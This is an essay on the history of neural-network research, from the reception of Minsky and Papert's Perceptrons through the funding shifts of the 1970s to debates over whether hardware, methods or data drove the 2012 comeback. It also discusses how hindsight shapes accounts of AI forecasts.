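The best evidence for the claim that *Perceptrons* killed the field comes from Minsky. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that people had published several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because it left nothing for students to do. In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert wrote that the AI community had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad. Olazaran noted that by then Minsky and Papert had an interest in playing down their role.

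By 1969, however, two of the three leading American groups had left the field. Bernard Widrow had run into trouble with his neural-network machines in the mid-1960s and was applying his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up neural networks in 1966, when funding ran out for its machine, Minos. Its members moved into robotics, and through it into symbolic AI.

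That left Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell, who was short of money before the book appeared. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. He said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. One reason was that Rosenblatt did not promise large practical results.

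Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, gave a different explanation at a 1971 tribute to him. He said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that required the research it funded to have a direct military use. The two accounts may refer to different funding, since Rosenblatt was also studying memory in rats and looking for a way to detect planets around other stars. Neither man blamed Minsky and Papert for the loss of funds.

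Rosenblatt kept working with the equipment he had. His last project, Tobermory, was a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, and its parts filled a large room. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his forty-third birthday, so the field lost its best-known advocate two years after the book came out.

More money might not have helped. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt for the Navy, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s because "the means of implementation were not there". Nils Nilsson, a member of the SRI group, said in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could find a way to train several layers.

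Schmidhuber disputes that last point. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, described a way to train networks with many layers. Their program added one layer at a time, fitting each new unit to the training examples by a standard statistical method and keeping only the units that did best on a separate set of examples. Ivakhnenko's networks soon had eight layers. The program never adjusted earlier layers after adding later ones, so it did not solve the problem as Rosenblatt saw it. Still, Nilsson's "no one" seems to cover only researchers whose work the American groups were using.

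Minsky and Papert's book did have an effect, because many people took its theorems about one-layer machines to apply to all neural networks. David Block, Rosenblatt's colleague, protested in a 1970 review that enthusiasts did not consider such a machine typical, and that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Olazaran argues persuasively that the protest failed because symbolic AI had ARPA's support, growing laboratories and the best access to digital computers, and few people were left to take Block's side. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 that anyone who had worked on networks in those years could attest to Minsky and Papert's dampening influence.

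Olazaran's theory leads him to say less about the technical problem. He treats Minsky and Papert's guess that deeper networks would be sterile as no better founded than Block's optimism. That is true, but the optimists also had to show a deep network learning something useful, and they couldn't. The decline therefore had several causes before 1969, the most important probably being the failure to train hidden layers and ARPA's preference for symbolic AI. Minsky and Papert's book came last and gave people who had already lost interest a respectable reason to stay away.

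Popular accounts often go further and blame the book for a general collapse of AI. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) describes the common belief that it led to an "AI winter" of about fifteen years without AI research. Haigh's membership figures for SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, make this very hard to believe. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, or one in eleven of the society's members. Membership may have grown faster than research, but it would not have nearly tripled in five years if research had stopped.

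Haigh thinks the story of a winter came from a few laboratories, such as those at MIT and Stanford, whose members wrote the memoirs. These laboratories had relied on generous ARPA funding and felt the new conditions most. Muehlhauser found that the standard histories disagree even about whether the field was declining or growing. Some date a winter from about 1973, while Nilsson called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

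Haigh's figures cover AI as a whole, but neural networks did almost disappear from American AI in the 1970s. The decline was milder elsewhere. Olazaran lists the researchers Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen and Igor Aleksander in Europe, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Most of the European work was closer to biology and psychology than to AI. In his famously hostile 1973 report on British AI, the mathematician James Lighthill gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI.

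### Who blamed the hardware

Many people in the 1980s had noticed how slow their computers were, although Hinton's list of what was wrong in 1986 implies otherwise. Moravec had been complaining since the 1970s, the DARPA study warned that hardware was holding back important applications, and engineers at Bell Labs built chips because simulation was too slow.

Terrence Sejnowski, one of the developers of NETtalk, even gave a number and a date. According to Olazaran, Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that simulating the brain as it runs would take at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times the speed of the largest general-purpose computer. The cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, so he expected that much power to cost $3 million by about 2015. In that year Nvidia sold a graphics card for $999 that did about 6 × 10¹² operations a second:

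10¹⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 170 cards, or about $170,000

The cards would need computers to hold them and would seldom reach peak speed, but the hardware still easily met Sejnowski's price. He wrongly expected this to take a new technology, perhaps optical computing.

The US government also blamed hardware for a time, though for the limits of other AI methods rather than neural networks. Haigh explained in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of 1983 rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition went well, but DARPA gave up the programme's best-known test, a self-driving vehicle, at the end of 1987. The programme was the period's most expensive attempt to act on the hardware theory, and it mostly disappointed its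 sponsors, though four years was a short trial and later work on self-driving cars built on research it had paid for.

A narrower version of the claim holds up better. People complained that computers were far slower than the brain or that experiments took too long, but very few wrote that back-propagation as it stood would recognise objects or transcribe speech with a million times the computing power. Waltz came close in 1987, as did Jeff Dean in 1990, by his own later recollection.

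Hinton did not take that view at the time either. In 1989 he wrote that a much faster chip was no panacea, because training time grew roughly as the cube of the number of weights. Krizhevsky's network had about 3,200 times as many weights as NETtalk. Scaling up NETtalk's training by Hinton's rule gives:

3,200³ × 4.7 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ interconnects

The actual training took about 7 × 10¹⁶, some 2,000 times fewer. In his later list, Hinton blames the computers of the 1980s for being slow, and they were. But in 1989 he thought large networks would need far more computing than they turned out to need, so he had less reason to expect that faster machines would be enough.

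### The late 1990s

The *Nature* review was right about machine-learning theorists, as remarks by Simard's group and the conference organisers confirm. The review also gave a reason, the common belief that training would get stuck in poor solutions. Vapnik had already made that complaint in print in 1995.

The review went too far in saying that speech recognition researchers ignored neural networks. Most used another technique, but Morgan's group in Berkeley worked on networks throughout the decade. Engineers kept using them too. Haigh wrote in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that Bell Labs' digit reader went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, although neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

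The timing also looked different to different groups. In 1994 Haigh helped to write a profile of Manchester's AI group, whose professor then described AI as mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success, the most recent being neural networks. By then, American specialists had been excited about them for eight years. Newcomers at Manchester were learning about neural networks in their ordinary courses just as some leading theorists were moving on from them.

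The decline of neural networks was partly a decline of AI as a whole. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. By the time AI recovered, many neural network researchers no longer considered themselves part of it. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

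### Computers, methods and data

Nobody could have trained Krizhevsky's network in 1989. Training it on the Sun-4 workstation used for the first zip-code network would have taken more than 50,000 years. Better methods alone would not have been enough. The best methods of 2019 needed 44 times less computing to reach the same accuracy, but training with them on the same machine would still have taken more than a thousand years.

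Faster machines were not enough either, because they helped other methods too. A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek had been training speech recognisers on large amounts of data since the 1970s, without neural networks. Much of its text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitised while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. Cheaper computers turned this approach into consumer products by the end of the 1990s. This supports Sutton's lesson about general methods and computing, but it doesn't explain why neural networks later replaced Jelinek's kind of system.

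Hooker's argument is part of the explanation. Neural networks run well on graphics cards, while many rival methods do not. Neural networks also handled large data sets better than support vector machines, which became slower as the data grew. But CNAPS owners had a machine suited to neural networks in the early 1990s and did not get Krizhevsky's result, because they lacked the memory and the data.

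Krizhevsky's photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, who were not working on neural networks, had built by collecting pictures from the web and paying people online to check the labels. Methods had improved as well. His hidden units output zero when their total input was negative and the total itself otherwise. This function takes less computation than a sigmoid and keeps a useful slope when the total is large. In a test, a smaller network reached a given error six times as fast with these units as with the older kind. To keep his much larger network from memorising its examples, he also shifted and recoloured the photographs and switched off hidden units at random during training.

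Sutton's essay partly allowed for this, noting that modern vision networks still use built-in knowledge, such as applying the same weights everywhere in a picture. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people had designed that feature, so computing had not won without human insight. Karpathy's re-run of the zip-code network supports Brooks on small problems, because better methods removed more errors than extra data did. Cyc supports Sutton. Doug Lenat began entering everyday knowledge by hand in 1983 and estimated that an encyclopedia's worth would take 2,000 person-years. According to Haigh, the collection has reached 30 million rules without achieving the general understanding Lenat had hoped for.

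Several researchers have tried to measure how much methods and hardware each contributed to progress. In 2013, Katja Grace compared progress in the two across six areas, including chess and the factoring of large numbers. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computing it took to match the accuracy of Krizhevsky's network. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied image recognition in 2022, and Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, studied language models in 2024.

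| Study | Period | Computing needed for the same result | Share of the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Mostly before 2013 | Not estimated as one figure | Methods gave 50–100% as much as hardware |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Halved every 16 months | Not estimated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Halved every 9 months (4 to 25) | Methods about equal to computing |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Halved every 8 months (5 to 14) | Computing 60–95%, methods 5–40% |

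The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they are wide. Over ten years, the computing needed falls about 16 millionfold if it halves every 5 months, but about 380-fold if it halves every 14 months.

Dividing the credit is also partly a matter of convention. Suppose an old method on an old computer makes 40% errors. A better method alone brings this to 30%, a faster computer alone to 25%, and both together to 10%. The computer gets credit for 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over the possible orders, as did Ho and colleagues:

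computer: (15 + 20) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points

method: (10 + 15) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points

The shares add up to the full 30 points, but 5 of those points come only from combining the two improvements, and the averaging splits them equally. Data is similarly hard to classify. Larger training runs usually use more text, so the studies tend to count extra data as computing. They count better-chosen text as a better method because it improves the result without more computation.

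Earlier estimates implied that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the main improvements one by one in small experiments, added estimates for the rest, and could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Much of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, whose advantage over the previous type grew with the amount of computing. If they are right, a researcher given the transformer in 1995 might have seen little benefit from it on the computers of the day.

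Three of the four studies in the table start in 2012, when the comeback had already happened. Grace's study covers earlier years, but mostly in areas unrelated to neural networks. No comparable estimate seems to exist for 1986 to 2012, the period the histories disagree about. The best evidence for that period is Karpathy's re-run, which covers only one small task. Computing clearly made the largest single difference in scale, and the 2012 network would have done much worse without ImageNet and several changes of method.

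### How hindsight shapes the accounts

People remember forecasts that came true. Suppose that in 1988 twenty people had each named a different year between 2011 and 2030 for a computer to match the brain. If it happened in any of those years, one of them would seem to have foreseen it, even if they had all guessed at random. Sejnowski's estimate of 2015 and Moravec's later dates now look impressive, but few accounts mention Moravec's first date, 1986, or the DARPA study's forecast for 1994, both of which proved far too early.

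Sutton's examples have the same weakness. He chose four fields in which methods that relied on more computing eventually succeeded, and left out cases such as the self-driving vehicle of the 1980s, where researchers expected better hardware to make existing methods work and it didn't, at least in the time they had. His claim also has no deadline, so no failure counts against it, because a method that has not yet benefited from more computing could still do so later.

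The failures that people do remember tend to be exaggerated in later accounts. Muehlhauser found this for several of the best-known early boasts about AI when he went back to their sources. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article misnamed Alan Turing as Ronald.

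Knowing the outcome also makes the route to it look obvious. In *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, the graphics industry analyst Jon Peddie wrote of AI's path through games and graphics chips, "Looking back, the path seems remarkably logical". In the same passage, he conceded that the people on that path often had no idea where it was leading. A history ending in 1975 could with good reason have described neural networks as a failed idea of the 1950s, and one ending in 2005 could have described them as useful for reading cheques but overtaken by better theory.

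Muehlhauser tried to allow for this by asking what he would have believed in the 1960s. He guessed he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI persuasive, but admitted he couldn't be confident.

Later histories also depend on which witnesses survived. Minsky, Papert, Hinton and LeCun gave interviews for decades and could revise their accounts as events unfolded, but Rosenblatt did not live to do the same. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *Perceptron*, a book about him that includes poems, wrote that he "left little of his voice to archival record", and they spent hours interviewing people who had known him. His view of why the money and interest went away may be lost. As early as 1991, Olazaran looked for Rosenblatt's personal reaction to *Perceptrons* and reported that evidence of it was very hard to find.
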